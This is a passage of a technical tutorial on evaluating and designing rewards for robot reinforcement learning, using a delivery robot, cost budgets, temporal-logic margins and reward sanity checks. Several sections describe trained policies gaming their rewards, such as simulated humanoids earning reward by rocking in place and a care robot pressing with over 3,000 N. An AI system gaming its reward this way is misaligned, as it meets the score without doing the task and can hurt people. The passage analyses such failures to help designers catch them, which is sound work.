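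Pass-fail thresholds solve this problem because runs that clear a threshold are tied on that check, so the next check matters. They also let a single number represent the order. With 4 points for safety, 2 for arrival and 1 for time, the slow run scores 7, the late run 4 and the fast run 3.

But averaging these numbers over many runs brings the trade-off back. A policy that always arrives on time but touches something in 10% of runs averages 6.6, while one that never touches anything but arrives in only half its runs averages 5.5. To keep safety first, the designer has to compare contact rates before looking at arrivals.

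That comparison can also be too strict. It would rank a useful policy with one contact in a thousand runs below a policy that never leaves the start. The designer can avoid this by setting a limit on the contact rate and choosing the policy that arrives most often among those within the limit.

### Set a budget for harm

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use such limits during training. They give each step a reward and a separate cost, and look for the policy π that solves

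maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of an episode, and b is the budget.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used set of simulated tasks built this way. In one task, a robot drives to a series of goals. The task's documentation, *Goal*, defines the reward as signed progress plus a bonus for each goal. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. Driving through a hazard, a marked area of floor, adds to the cost but doesn't change the reward. The *CRAX* benchmark (2026) also has costs for speeding and for leaving a permitted region.

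A cost budget limits only the harms that the cost function counts. The first level with obstacles has eight hazards and one vase, but hitting the vase adds nothing to the cost. The next level has ten vases, and hitting them does add to the cost. A policy with zero cost at the easier level may therefore have hit the vase.

Staying within a cost limit doesn't show that a robot did its job. The usual limit is 25 per episode. On the easier level, Ji and colleagues found that PPO, which ignores the cost, reached almost twice that limit. Of eight algorithms that take the cost into account, four stayed within the limit, and they earned between 46% and 72% of PPO's reward. On the same task with a four-legged robot, two algorithms had no cost but also earned no reward.

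A budget of 25, scaled down to the delivery robot's 480 steps, would allow 12 steps of contact. The fast run has only five, so it ranks first under this rule.

Many algorithms enforce the budget by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. They raise λ while the average cost is above the budget and lower it when the average falls below. The learner still maximises a weighted sum, but the budget determines the weight.

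### Why a low average cost can include bad runs

The budget usually applies to the average over episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. The average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

They measured this effect by averaging the cost of the worst tenth of episodes. On the easier *Goal* level, policies trained with the CPO algorithm had an average cost of 19, which is within the budget. In their worst tenth of episodes, the average was 139, so the robot spent about 139 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. Those episodes account for almost three quarters of the total cost. The policies also earned only about a ninth of the reward that the best ones earned.

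No navigation policy that Tetteh and Fleming tested kept the worst tenth of episodes within the cost budget. When they penalised cost more heavily, the robots stopped earning reward before their worst episodes became acceptable. Several methods succeeded on simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit. The navigation tasks were crowded with hazards, and most results come from three training runs, so this doesn't show that navigation policies can't meet the budget.

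Mathematical guarantees often have the same limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy tried during learning has an expected cost within the budget, but notes that a single run can still exceed it. Constraints on each step, as in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), are stricter in one respect, because a low cost at one step can't offset too high a cost at another.

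Two details of the calculation can also make costs look lower than they are. Ji and colleagues define the expected cost with discounting, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a scrape at step 80, about where the delivery robot rounds the wall, counts for less than half as much as one at the start. *OmniSafe* (2023), a library of training algorithms, explains that some methods stop an episode once the violations pass the limit, so their reported cost can be exactly 25.00 whatever the robot would have done next.

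Cost can't be negative, so an average of zero means every run had zero cost. Zero is the only sensible budget for contact with people. A budget above zero suits harms that build up gradually, such as noise or wear on the motors.

### Write the rule as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens over time. In it, the rule "reach the goal within 480 steps and always keep 0.1 m of clearance" becomes

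F₍₀,₄₈₀₎ (d < 0.20) ∧ G₍₀,₄₈₀₎ (c ≥ 0.10)

where d is the shortest-path distance to the goal and c is the clearance, both in metres. F means "at some step in this range", G means "at every step in this range", and ∧ means "and". If the run ends early, G covers the steps up to the end.

A program can check the formula on any trajectory and also calculate a margin of satisfaction, often called robustness. "At some step" becomes a maximum, while "at every step" and "and" become minimums:

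margin = min( max(0.20 − dₜ), min(cₜ − 0.10) )

with the inner maximum and minimum taken over the steps t of the run. As with the arrival margin, a positive value means a pass.

| Run | Arrival part | Clearance part | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 | −0.10 m |
| Slow | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.05 m |
| Late | 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | −0.80 m |

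The slow run would still pass if every recorded distance were wrong by just under 5 cm. That margin is smaller than the 7 cm average error Kadian and colleagues found in their tracking system, so a physical test with that system couldn't confirm the pass.

The margin is a poor way to rank failures. Clearance can't fall below zero, so its part of the margin is never worse than −0.10 m, however hard the robot hits the wall. A run that stays more than 0.30 m from the goal so ranks below one that hits the wall but still reaches the goal. Dividing each part by its worst likely value (0.10 m for clearance and 7.8 m for arrival) changes the fast run's margin to −1 and the late run's to about −0.1, which reverses their order. But the divisors are weights, so the designer has to justify them.

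To match the arrival check, the first part of the formula would also have to require that the robot has issued DONE and is at rest. The margin does not measure spare time, so arriving at step 479 counts the same as arriving at step 200.

### The delivery robot's verdict

For this robot, it makes sense to combine three of these rules:

- **For a run:** it passes only if it passes all six checks.
- **For failed runs:** the log sorts them by their most serious failure. The order is contact with a person, crossing the line at the stairs, contact with a wall or object, too little clearance, failure to arrive on time, and poor motion.
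- **For a policy:** the designer sets a limit before training on the rate of each of the first four failures, with zero for people and stairs. Among the policies within all the limits, the one with the most passing runs is best.

Under these rules the slow run passes, and the late run is a less serious failure than the fast one.

### Train on the tests themselves

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) replaces the handwritten reward with tests on whole trajectories. Pass-fail tests return 0 or 1 and define success. Indicative tests return a number, such as average speed, and guide learning. The goal is a policy whose trajectories pass every pass-fail test, so the designer sets a threshold for each requirement and doesn't need to choose weights.

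The method has to decide which of two imperfect trajectories is closer to passing everything. It compares them in this order:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the trajectory that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass the same number, the hardest test that only one of them passes decides. The hardest test is the one that past trajectories have passed least often.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the indicative tests decide, starting with the one on which past results suggest the most room for improvement.
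5. If these are equal too, the trajectories tie.

A small neural network then learns a return R that agrees with these comparisons. Its inputs are the results of the indicative tests, and its estimate of the probability that trajectory 1 is better than trajectory 2 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For example, returns of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the comparisons. A second network divides each trajectory's return into rewards for single steps, and a standard algorithm trains the policy on those rewards. The program updates both networks as new trajectories come in.

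Yu and colleagues prove that a common type of training brings the policy closer to the policies that always pass, provided that a trajectory further from passing every check never gets a higher return than one that is closer. The proof relies on the true distance from passing, which nobody knows during training. The five-step comparison is a practical substitute, but it doesn't have this guarantee.

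The comparison also doesn't put safety first. The delivery robot's fast run and late run each pass four of the six checks, so the hardest test decides between them. If 10% of past runs arrived on time and 40% kept enough clearance, arriving on time is the harder test, and the fast run wins despite its scrape. If the rates later rise to 90% and 80%, clearance becomes the harder test and the late run wins. Yu and colleagues say that designers can change the order to suit the task. For a robot that works near people, the safety tests should come before the count.

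Each safety test also needs a matching indicative test. If the designer writes a pass-fail test for contact but doesn't measure contact or clearance, the return network has no input that distinguishes a scrape from a near miss.

### What happened on Walker-Run

In Walker-Run, a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast while keeping its torso upright and high enough. Yu and colleagues compared two versions of their method with SAC, a standard algorithm, which they trained on the task's handcrafted reward. The two versions differ in how they keep the learned return from changing too abruptly.

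| Measure | Target | Handcrafted reward | Tests, version ES | Tests, version GN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of torso angle | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Forward speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |

The policy trained on the handcrafted reward missed the height target, while both test-driven policies met it on average. No policy reached the target speed, so the test-driven policies met two of the three targets and the handcrafted-reward policy met one.

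The handcrafted reward is

(3 · stand + upright)/4 × (5 · move + 1)/6

where each of the three terms measures how well the robot meets one requirement. Suppose that each term is at most 1. A robot with perfect posture and a move score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.83. If it lets its stand score fall to 0.9 and raises its move score to 0.9, it gets 0.85. The formula gives height three times the weight of uprightness, yet it still pays the robot to crouch slightly if this makes it faster.

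The test-driven policies fluctuated more in all three measures. Yu and colleagues think this is because the tests evaluate whole trajectories instead of single moments, and they suggest adding a test for variation in height. The fluctuation also matters for the verdict, because the height test requires at least 1.2 at every step and the table contains averages. An average of 1.30 doesn't show that the robot never dipped below the limit.

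Thresholds don't remove trade-offs either. With a target speed of 8, raising the required cosine of the torso angle from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the achieved speed from 7.34 to 5.55.

### When the checks become the target

A policy trained to meet a threshold tends to only just meet it. When Yu and colleagues set target speeds of 2, 4 and 6, with the loosest limit on torso angle, the robot ran at 2.05, 4.01 and 5.86. A delivery robot trained to keep 0.10 m of clearance might likewise settle at about 0.10 m, where a small error causes a failure. It is safer to train with a stricter threshold, such as 0.15 m, and test with 0.10 m.

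Designers can also optimise the checks indirectly, by searching for a reward that produces good results on them. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, have a language model write and revise reward functions for a robot that drives through simulated crowds. The search has three stages:

1. The program ranks recorded trajectories by a fixed rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. It keeps the reward functions whose rankings agree best with this rule.
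2. It trains a small policy on each reward for 8,000 steps and gives the results to the language model, which edits the code.
3. It repeats this with full policies, trained for 10 million steps each.

The table compares the final reward with the handcrafted reward of CrowdNav++, an earlier system that uses the same policy design. The simulated people vary in size and speed and may change their destinations.

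| Metric | CrowdNav++ | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 89.35% | 93.22% |
| Collisions | 7.88% | 4.47% |
| Timeouts | 2.77% | 2.31% |
| Intrusion time | 4.18 | 7.71 |
| Closest distance to a person | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Intrusion time, the share of time the robot spends where the simulator predicts people will walk, almost doubled even though collisions fell by more than 40%. The robot may have learned to cut in front of people without hitting them, which would frighten someone in a real corridor.

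Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that a metric can get worse even when the optimiser has access to it. The language model weighed all the metrics together, with no fixed limit on intrusion, and the first-stage rule leaves intrusion out. Because the search had access to both of the metrics that got worse, the experiment doesn't show what happens to a check that nobody optimises.

The success rate also understates how much the last stage improved the policy for a robot among people. It rose only from 92.93% to 93.22%, but collisions fell from 5.85% to 4.47%, while timeouts rose from 1.35% to 2.31%.

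Even the reward function that seeds such a search needs checking. The seed printed for EvoNav is meant to reward progress towards the goal, but its formula rewards distance from the start. The delivery robot could collect about 18 points per step by standing in the far corner of its room, but only a single 10-point reward for arriving. The search rewrites the seed, so the final reward may not contain this error.

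### Keep some checks and cases out of training

Once a check has shaped the reward, it becomes a proxy, and a good result on it is weaker evidence. Designers should therefore keep part of the evaluation out of the reward and avoid using it to choose between rewards, settings or checkpoints.

Hiding a safety requirement from training altogether would be a mistake, because a robot that gets no signal about clearance has no incentive to keep any, as Hao's experiment with the two pillars showed. Instead, the designer can train on one measurement of a requirement and test on another. For example, the delivery robot's reward can penalise small gaps calculated from the simulator's map, while the final test uses a bump sensor on the physical robot. If a policy's reward covers only contact and clearance, intrusion time would also be a good check to withhold from training.

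The designer should withhold test cases too. In the training rooms, the opening could always be at the north end of the wall, as in the example. Withheld rooms could have the opening at the south end, or a person standing in it. A policy that has memorised one route would fail there even if it passed every check in the training rooms.

Choosing among rewards can inflate a score in the same way as choosing among checkpoints. Suppose a team tries 20 rewards, and each produces a policy that truly passes 90% of runs. If the team tests each policy on 100 episodes, the highest score will probably be about 95%, by luck. That policy would score about 90% on fresh episodes.

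Withheld checks and cases lose their value with use. If the delivery robot fails in a withheld room and the team changes the reward in response, that room is now part of the training process, and the team needs a new withheld room to test the next policy.

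## Test the checks and the reward on hand-made trajectories

A wrong sign or unit in a check's code can make it pass every run or fail every run. If training then produces a policy that scores badly, the designer can't tell whether the problem is in the policy, the reward or the check. Before training, the designer can find many of these errors in an afternoon by running a few simple policies with known results.

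### Scripted policies with known verdicts

A scripted policy is a few lines of hand-written code, such as "drive east at 0.5 m/s until time runs out". The designer writes down the expected result of each check, runs the script in the simulator and compares the actual results with the expected ones. The table gives the expected results of nine scripts for the delivery robot. The planner is a program that works out a route from the map.

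| Script | Arrival | Collision | Clearance | Boundary | Time | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Issue DONE at the start | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Drive straight at the goal | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Act at random, never issue DONE | fail | either | either | either | fail | fail |
| Follow the planner's path, 0.15 m from the wall | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
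| Follow the planner's path, 0.05 m from the wall | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Follow the planner's path, alternating between 0.5 and 0.3 m/s | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Cross the goal, stop 1 m beyond it, issue DONE | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Drive out through the doorway to the stairs | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Every column contains at least one pass and one fail. This matters because a check that has only ever passed runs may be unable to fail one. In the second row, a robot that gives up at once passes five of the six checks, which is why the verdict requires all six.

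The designer should predict each run's measurements as well as its verdict. The robot that drives straight at the goal should touch the wall when its centre is at x = 4.80, at 0.5 m/s. If the log records contact at x = 5.00, the check is treating the robot as a point. The clean run, 0.15 m from the wall, should be about 8.3 m long, take about 190 steps and have an SPL of 0.96. These scripts should speed up and slow down at 0.2 m/s², because the motion check's limit is 0.25 m/s² and a rounding error could fail a run exactly at that limit.

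The clean run also shows that the checks don't contradict each other. If no script can pass all six, a policy that fails may have had no way to succeed.

*RVN-Bench* uses a planner to produce both safe and unsafe runs as training data. The planner widens the obstacles on the map and computes the shortest path between them. The path is safe if the obstacles are widened by more than the robot's radius. With less widening, the robot can hit something. For the delivery robot, widening the wall by 0.35 m gives the clean run, and 0.25 m leaves a gap of 0.05 m. At 0.15 m, the robot hits the wall's tip and should stop there. If it slides round the tip and arrives, the simulator still allows sliding.

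The random script has no expected result on the contact check, but it gets the robot into positions that nobody would think to script, such as pushing backwards into a corner, and these may crash the program. A second version can include DONE among its random actions. If it picks DONE on one step in ten, the average episode lasts ten steps, or one second. That is rarely enough time to reach the goal, so almost any arrival in the log points to an error.

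Some cases are easier to write directly as a list of positions, without the simulator:

- The robot stops 0.19 m from the goal, then 0.21 m from it.
- It issues DONE on step 480, then on step 481.
- Two successive positions lie on opposite sides of the wall. The collision check should find the crossing between them.
- The room and the trajectory are mirrored from north to south. No verdict should change.

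### Scripts that try to cheat

A designer can also write scripts meant to pass the checks without doing the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write rewards, gives an example from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for human-shaped robots. On walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two people who watched recordings judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

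Something odd in training could have caused this, so the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a reward comparable to the trained policies'. Both raters co-wrote the paper, so their judgements of naturalness are weak evidence. The hand-written policies are stronger evidence, because anyone can see that a robot rocking in place is not walking or crawling.

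The same paper describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Testing the score on a scripted trajectory in which the robot pressed far too hard would have shown that the score did not limit force.

For the delivery robot, one cheating script could issue DONE while crossing the goal at full speed, and another could stop 0.5 m from the goal but on the other side of a wall. Both should fail the arrival check.

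### Eight sanity checks for a reward

A reward also takes a trajectory and gives a number, so the designer can add up the reward for every script without training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

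| Look for | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | A bonus for driving in the middle of the opening |
| 2. Trajectories ranked in the wrong order | A crash earns more than staying parked |
| 3. Too much tolerance for risk | The reward favours driving even if one trip in ten ends in a crash |
| 4. Loopholes that a policy can learn | Circling near the goal earns reward |
| 5. Missing outcomes | No term for jerk |
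| 6. Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs, which both count damage to the robot |
| 7. Design by trial and error | Raising the time penalty until one algorithm learns faster |
| 8. An incomplete description | A paper that doesn't say how long a step lasts |

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Staying in lane usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

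Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, eight of which used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the outcome or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, ending rules and step length, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine teams for the missing details.

To find loopholes, they suggest taking a trajectory that contains bad behaviour, removing that behaviour with as few edits as possible, and comparing the two returns. If the bad version has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. A designer who suspects that the delivery robot is being rewarded for driving back and forth can add one round trip to the clean run and see whether the return rises.

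### Crash, stay parked or arrive

For the second sanity check, Knox and colleagues compared three trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that reaches the destination. Almost anyone would rank the crash last. Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

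One of these rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 point per metre along the route and a little for gaining speed. According to Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, it subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and only 0.00002 for destroying the car. A successful 1 km trip scores 1,003 points, a crash halfway scores 501, and staying parked scores 0.

Designers can compare whole policies in the same way. For example, Knox and colleagues note that a progress reward scores a car that always stops halfway as highly as one that completes half of its trips and does not start the rest.

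### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank the three trips correctly and still tolerate far too many crashes. The third sanity check measures this with an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the return of each trip and p is the probability of arriving. Solving for p gives

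p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))

If a policy arrives more often than this rate, driving earns more reward on average than staying parked. The formula is useful only if a crash earns less than staying parked and staying parked earns less than arriving. If a crash earns more than staying parked, the policy is better rewarded for driving even when every trip ends in a crash.

One of the two rewards that passed the ranking test was for crossing road junctions. It gives 1 for arriving and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every step. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for arriving, −10.1 for crashing and −1 for standing still until time runs out, so

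p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

This reward favours driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. At about 20 m per trip, that is one crash every 0.11 km.

The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues' rough estimate is that a policy at that level would crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The comparison is crude, because that reward was for a car moving through crowds at walking pace, and another of the nine was for a racing game. But the gap would still be very wide even if the estimate were far off.

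The result also depends on the return assigned to staying parked. For four of the nine rewards, including the two that passed the ranking test, Knox and colleagues penalise the parked car for standing still until the time limit. Under the strictest reward, staying parked then scores −120 and a successful trip scores −31. If the car instead never left the garage and scored 0, not driving would score higher than a successful trip. The seven wrong rankings don't depend on this choice, since the crash has a positive return in all of them.

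### An audit of a published reward

The same method works on *RVN-Bench*. Its reward at each step is

- 1.0 if the robot reaches a goal,
- −0.1 if it collides, which ends the episode,
- otherwise its progress in metres along the shortest path, minus 0.01.

On the delivery robot's 8 m route, with 160 steps and no discounting, the three trips have these returns:

arrival: 8 − 1.6 + 1 = 7.4

crash halfway: 4 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 3.1

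parked: 0

The reward therefore ranks a crash at the halfway point higher than staying parked. Staying parked scores 0 only if nobody sends the robot out. If the robot is sent out and stands still for all 480 steps, it loses 4.8, which puts it even further below the crash. The benchmark's own robot moves 0.25 m per step, so it loses less to the step penalty, but the ranking is the same.

Any collision penalty above 3.2 would correct the ranking but could still leave the risk tolerance far too high. With a penalty of 5, the crash returns −1.8 and the indifference point is 1.8/9.2, or about 0.20, so the reward would favour driving even if nearly 80% of trips ended in a crash. The penalty would have to be about 7,400 to move the indifference point to one crash per thousand trips.

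These figures compare driving with not driving. A policy that is already driving still has a reason to avoid the wall, because a crash halfway loses it the other 4.3 points. For this policy, comparing two routes is more useful. Keeping 0.10 m from the wall's tip adds about four steps, which lowers the reward by 0.04. The tighter route therefore has the higher expected reward unless it raises the risk of a crash by more than 0.04/4.3, or about one percentage point, and few people would accept that much extra risk to save 0.4 s.

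The table gives the returns of the scripts under this reward, assuming that the robot drives at the commanded speed from the first step.

| Script | Verdict | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's path, 0.05 m from the wall | fails clearance | 7.37 |
| Planner's path, 0.15 m from the wall | passes | 7.33 |
| Planner's path, alternating speeds | fails motion | 6.91 |
| Crash halfway | fails collision | 3.1 |
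| Drive straight at the goal | fails collision | about 0 |
| Issue DONE at the start | fails arrival | about 0 |
| Stand still for 480 steps | fails arrival | −4.8 |

The clean run should come first but comes second, because the reward has no term for clearance.

*RVN-Bench* judges safety separately from this reward, by reporting collisions per kilometre. It also provides a cost of 1.0 per collision for algorithms that limit costs. The only such algorithm it tested, PPO-Lagrangian, had 13.7 collisions per kilometre in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 15.5 for ordinary PPO. The improvement was small and left the robot far above its cost limit of 0.0001, so a designer can't assume that training with a separate cost will keep a policy within its limit.

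### Would a heavy penalty teach the robot not to move?

Many designers keep collision penalties low on purpose. An untrained policy crashes often, and if each crash loses thousands of points, the policy may learn to stand still and never learn to drive safely.

The numbers support this worry. If a policy crashes halfway in a share q of its trips and otherwise arrives, driving has a higher return than staying parked only while the penalty is below

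7.4 · (1 − q)/q + 3.2

| Share of trips that end in a crash | Highest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 11 |
| 10% | about 70 |
| 1% | about 740 |
| 0.1% | about 7,400 |

The best policy in *RVN-Bench*'s main comparison would crash on about 3% of 8 m trips. With a crash penalty above about 240, it would get more reward by staying parked. Staying parked is the right choice under a standard of one crash per thousand trips, but it doesn't help the policy improve.

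Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should describe what people want, so it should not become more lenient because the current policy is poor. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, such as one trained by imitation, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty is then temporary shaping, and once it ends, the best policy is the one that scores highest under the true reward.

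The designer could use the table above as a schedule for the second method, raising the penalty towards 70 when the delivery robot's crash rate falls to 10%, and towards 740 when it falls to 1%. Knox and colleagues did not test this, and a learner may struggle when its reward keeps changing. The delivery robot's verdict avoids part of the problem by limiting the contact rate, so the final decision doesn't depend on the penalty.

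### What happens when people tune rewards by trial and error

In trial-and-error design, the designer trains a policy, watches it, changes the reward and repeats. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward.

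Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

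One experiment trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. It then changed one setting of the learning algorithm, such as the discount factor, and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, so the best reward for one learner may not be best for another. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12.

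Across 107 rewards, the correlation between four algorithms' performance ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In one case, DDQN learned well from a reward from which A2C learned almost nothing. A reward's success with one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another. Some of the 5,196 rewards described the task wrongly, so these correlations don't show that good rewards in particular fail to carry over.

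Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. On average, each person tried about four rewards.

- **Invalid rewards:** 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, and more of them failed when the corners were opposite.
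- **Overfitting:** Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

The second figure uses a broad definition of overfitting. It includes people who chose the best reward for their own algorithm if a reward they discarded worked better with any one of the three algorithms. The discarded reward had to do better by only 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Some differences were much larger, though. One person discarded a reward that gave DDQN about 28 steps without hunger per episode and submitted one that gave it 0.2.

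The invalid rewards are more relevant to hand-made trajectories. Most of the participants (83%) had scored each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores would add up. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both. The best policy was then to stay at the water and keep drinking, which can earn up to 60 points in an episode without eating. A closeness bonus that rewards a robot for hovering near its goal makes the same mistake. Adding up the reward for a script that only drinks would have revealed the problem in a minute, with no training.

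The experiments used one small grid world, so the percentages may be quite different for robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides some related evidence, but it doesn't repeat the experiment, since it trains every reward for a given benchmark with the same algorithm. It tested 30 design choices for programs that revise rewards automatically, and only four clearly helped. Several choices the researchers had expected to help made little difference.

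Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune shaping kept separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward if watching a policy shows that they misunderstood the task, but not because learning is slow.

### Measure how well a reward agrees with people

Several recent methods turn these comparisons into a score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how closely the preferences a reward implies between sets of trajectories match a person's. It warns that the score can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a measure of this kind both to tune rewards and to learn them.

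CARD, one of the methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, runs such a test automatically. It stores trajectories from earlier rounds and trains a policy on a new reward only if that reward ranks the successful trajectories above the failures. CARD used about a tenth of the training steps of the other methods, and its performance was lower than theirs by less than that difference would suggest. But most of the reduction in training steps came from trying one reward per round instead of eight, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test helped.

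A designer can calculate a simple version by hand. The delivery robot's verdict ranks five of the scripts in this order, from best to worst: the clean run, the run with alternating speeds, standing still, passing 0.05 m from the wall, and crashing halfway. The *RVN-Bench* reward agrees with this order on six of the ten pairs. It ranks the close pass above the clean run, the run with alternating speeds and standing still, and it ranks the crash above standing still.

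Two changes fix three of the four errors. A collision penalty of 10 lowers the crash's return to about −7, below the −4.8 for standing still. A penalty of 0.05 for each step within 0.10 m of the wall lowers the close pass's return to about 6.5, below both the clean run and the run with alternating speeds.

The reward still ranks the close pass above standing still. Reversing that order would take a clearance penalty of about 0.7 per step, which could stop the robot from using narrow openings. The designer may therefore prefer to leave the order as it is and let the clearance check catch such runs. The score treats every pair as equally important. With the collision penalty at 10, the reward matches the intended ranking on nine pairs out of ten, but driving has a higher expected reward than standing still even if half of all trips end in a crash. The designer therefore also has to calculate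 the indifference point.

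## Choose the test cases and the number of runs

We judge a policy by rates, such as how often the delivery robot touches a wall. A rate depends on the situations tested, and one measured in 20 runs can be far from the true value. A test case is the starting situation of one run, including the room, the start and goal, the behaviour of any people, and a seed (a number that fixes the simulator's random choices).

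### Draw the test cases

The designer should describe the deliveries the robot will make in use, then draw cases at random from that description. Hand-picked cases tend to be ones the designer already had in mind during training.

Some of the test rooms must be withheld from training. Within each room, the designer can sort pairs of start and goal by difficulty. A simple measure of difficulty is the shortest-path distance divided by the straight-line distance. This ratio is 1 in an empty room and 2 for the delivery robot's route around the wall. A policy that drives straight at the goal succeeds whenever the ratio is 1. The length of the route and the width of its narrowest gap also affect difficulty.

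Each difficulty group needs its own success rate, because the overall average depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose the robot succeeds in 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of both gives an average of 84%. If four in five real deliveries are easy, the robot will succeed in about 92% of all deliveries.

People should move during the test. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most datasets for robots that follow written directions, the surroundings stay still during a run, and that robots trained on these datasets struggle with people and pets. The delivery robot's test cases should differ in when a person appears, how fast they walk and whether they step aside. One of the hardest cases is a person coming round the tip of the wall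 from the other side, because the robot and the person can't see each other until they are close.

The tests should also include sensor faults. If the camera image freezes for 1 s, the robot can drive 0.5 m on old information, which is more than its stopping distance of 0.35 m. Other cases can include missing parts of a laser scan or drift in the robot's position estimate. The designer should start each fault at a random time, and add some faults that begin just before the robot reaches the tip.

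### Include cases where the robot should refuse

Sometimes the right decision is not to deliver. The delivery robot is 0.40 m wide and must keep 0.10 m of clearance on each side, so it needs an opening at least 0.60 m wide.

| Width of the only opening | Right response |
|---|---|
| 0.35 m | refuse, because the robot doesn't fit |
| 0.50 m | refuse, because the robot fits but would fail the clearance check |
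| 0.70 m | deliver |

The robot should also refuse if the goal is beyond the line at the stairs or if its laser scanner returns no readings.

The arrival check fails every refusal, so these cases need a different rule. The robot passes if it signals that it can't deliver, stops within the time limit and meets the collision, clearance and boundary checks. It may drive up to the opening first to see how wide it is. A policy that refuses every delivery would pass all these cases, so the designer should also count how often the robot refuses a delivery it could have made.

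### Fix the plan before the first run

The plan should list the cases, their seeds, the number of runs and the reasons for excluding a run. Excluding a run is reasonable if the tracking system loses the robot, but a flat battery should count as a failure if the robot is supposed to manage its own charging.

Excluding runs can noticeably change the success rate. If the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the tester finds reasons to drop five of the failures, the rate rises to 94.7%. Someone who doesn't know which runs succeeded should therefore apply the exclusion rules, and the tester should repeat each excluded case and report the number of exclusions.

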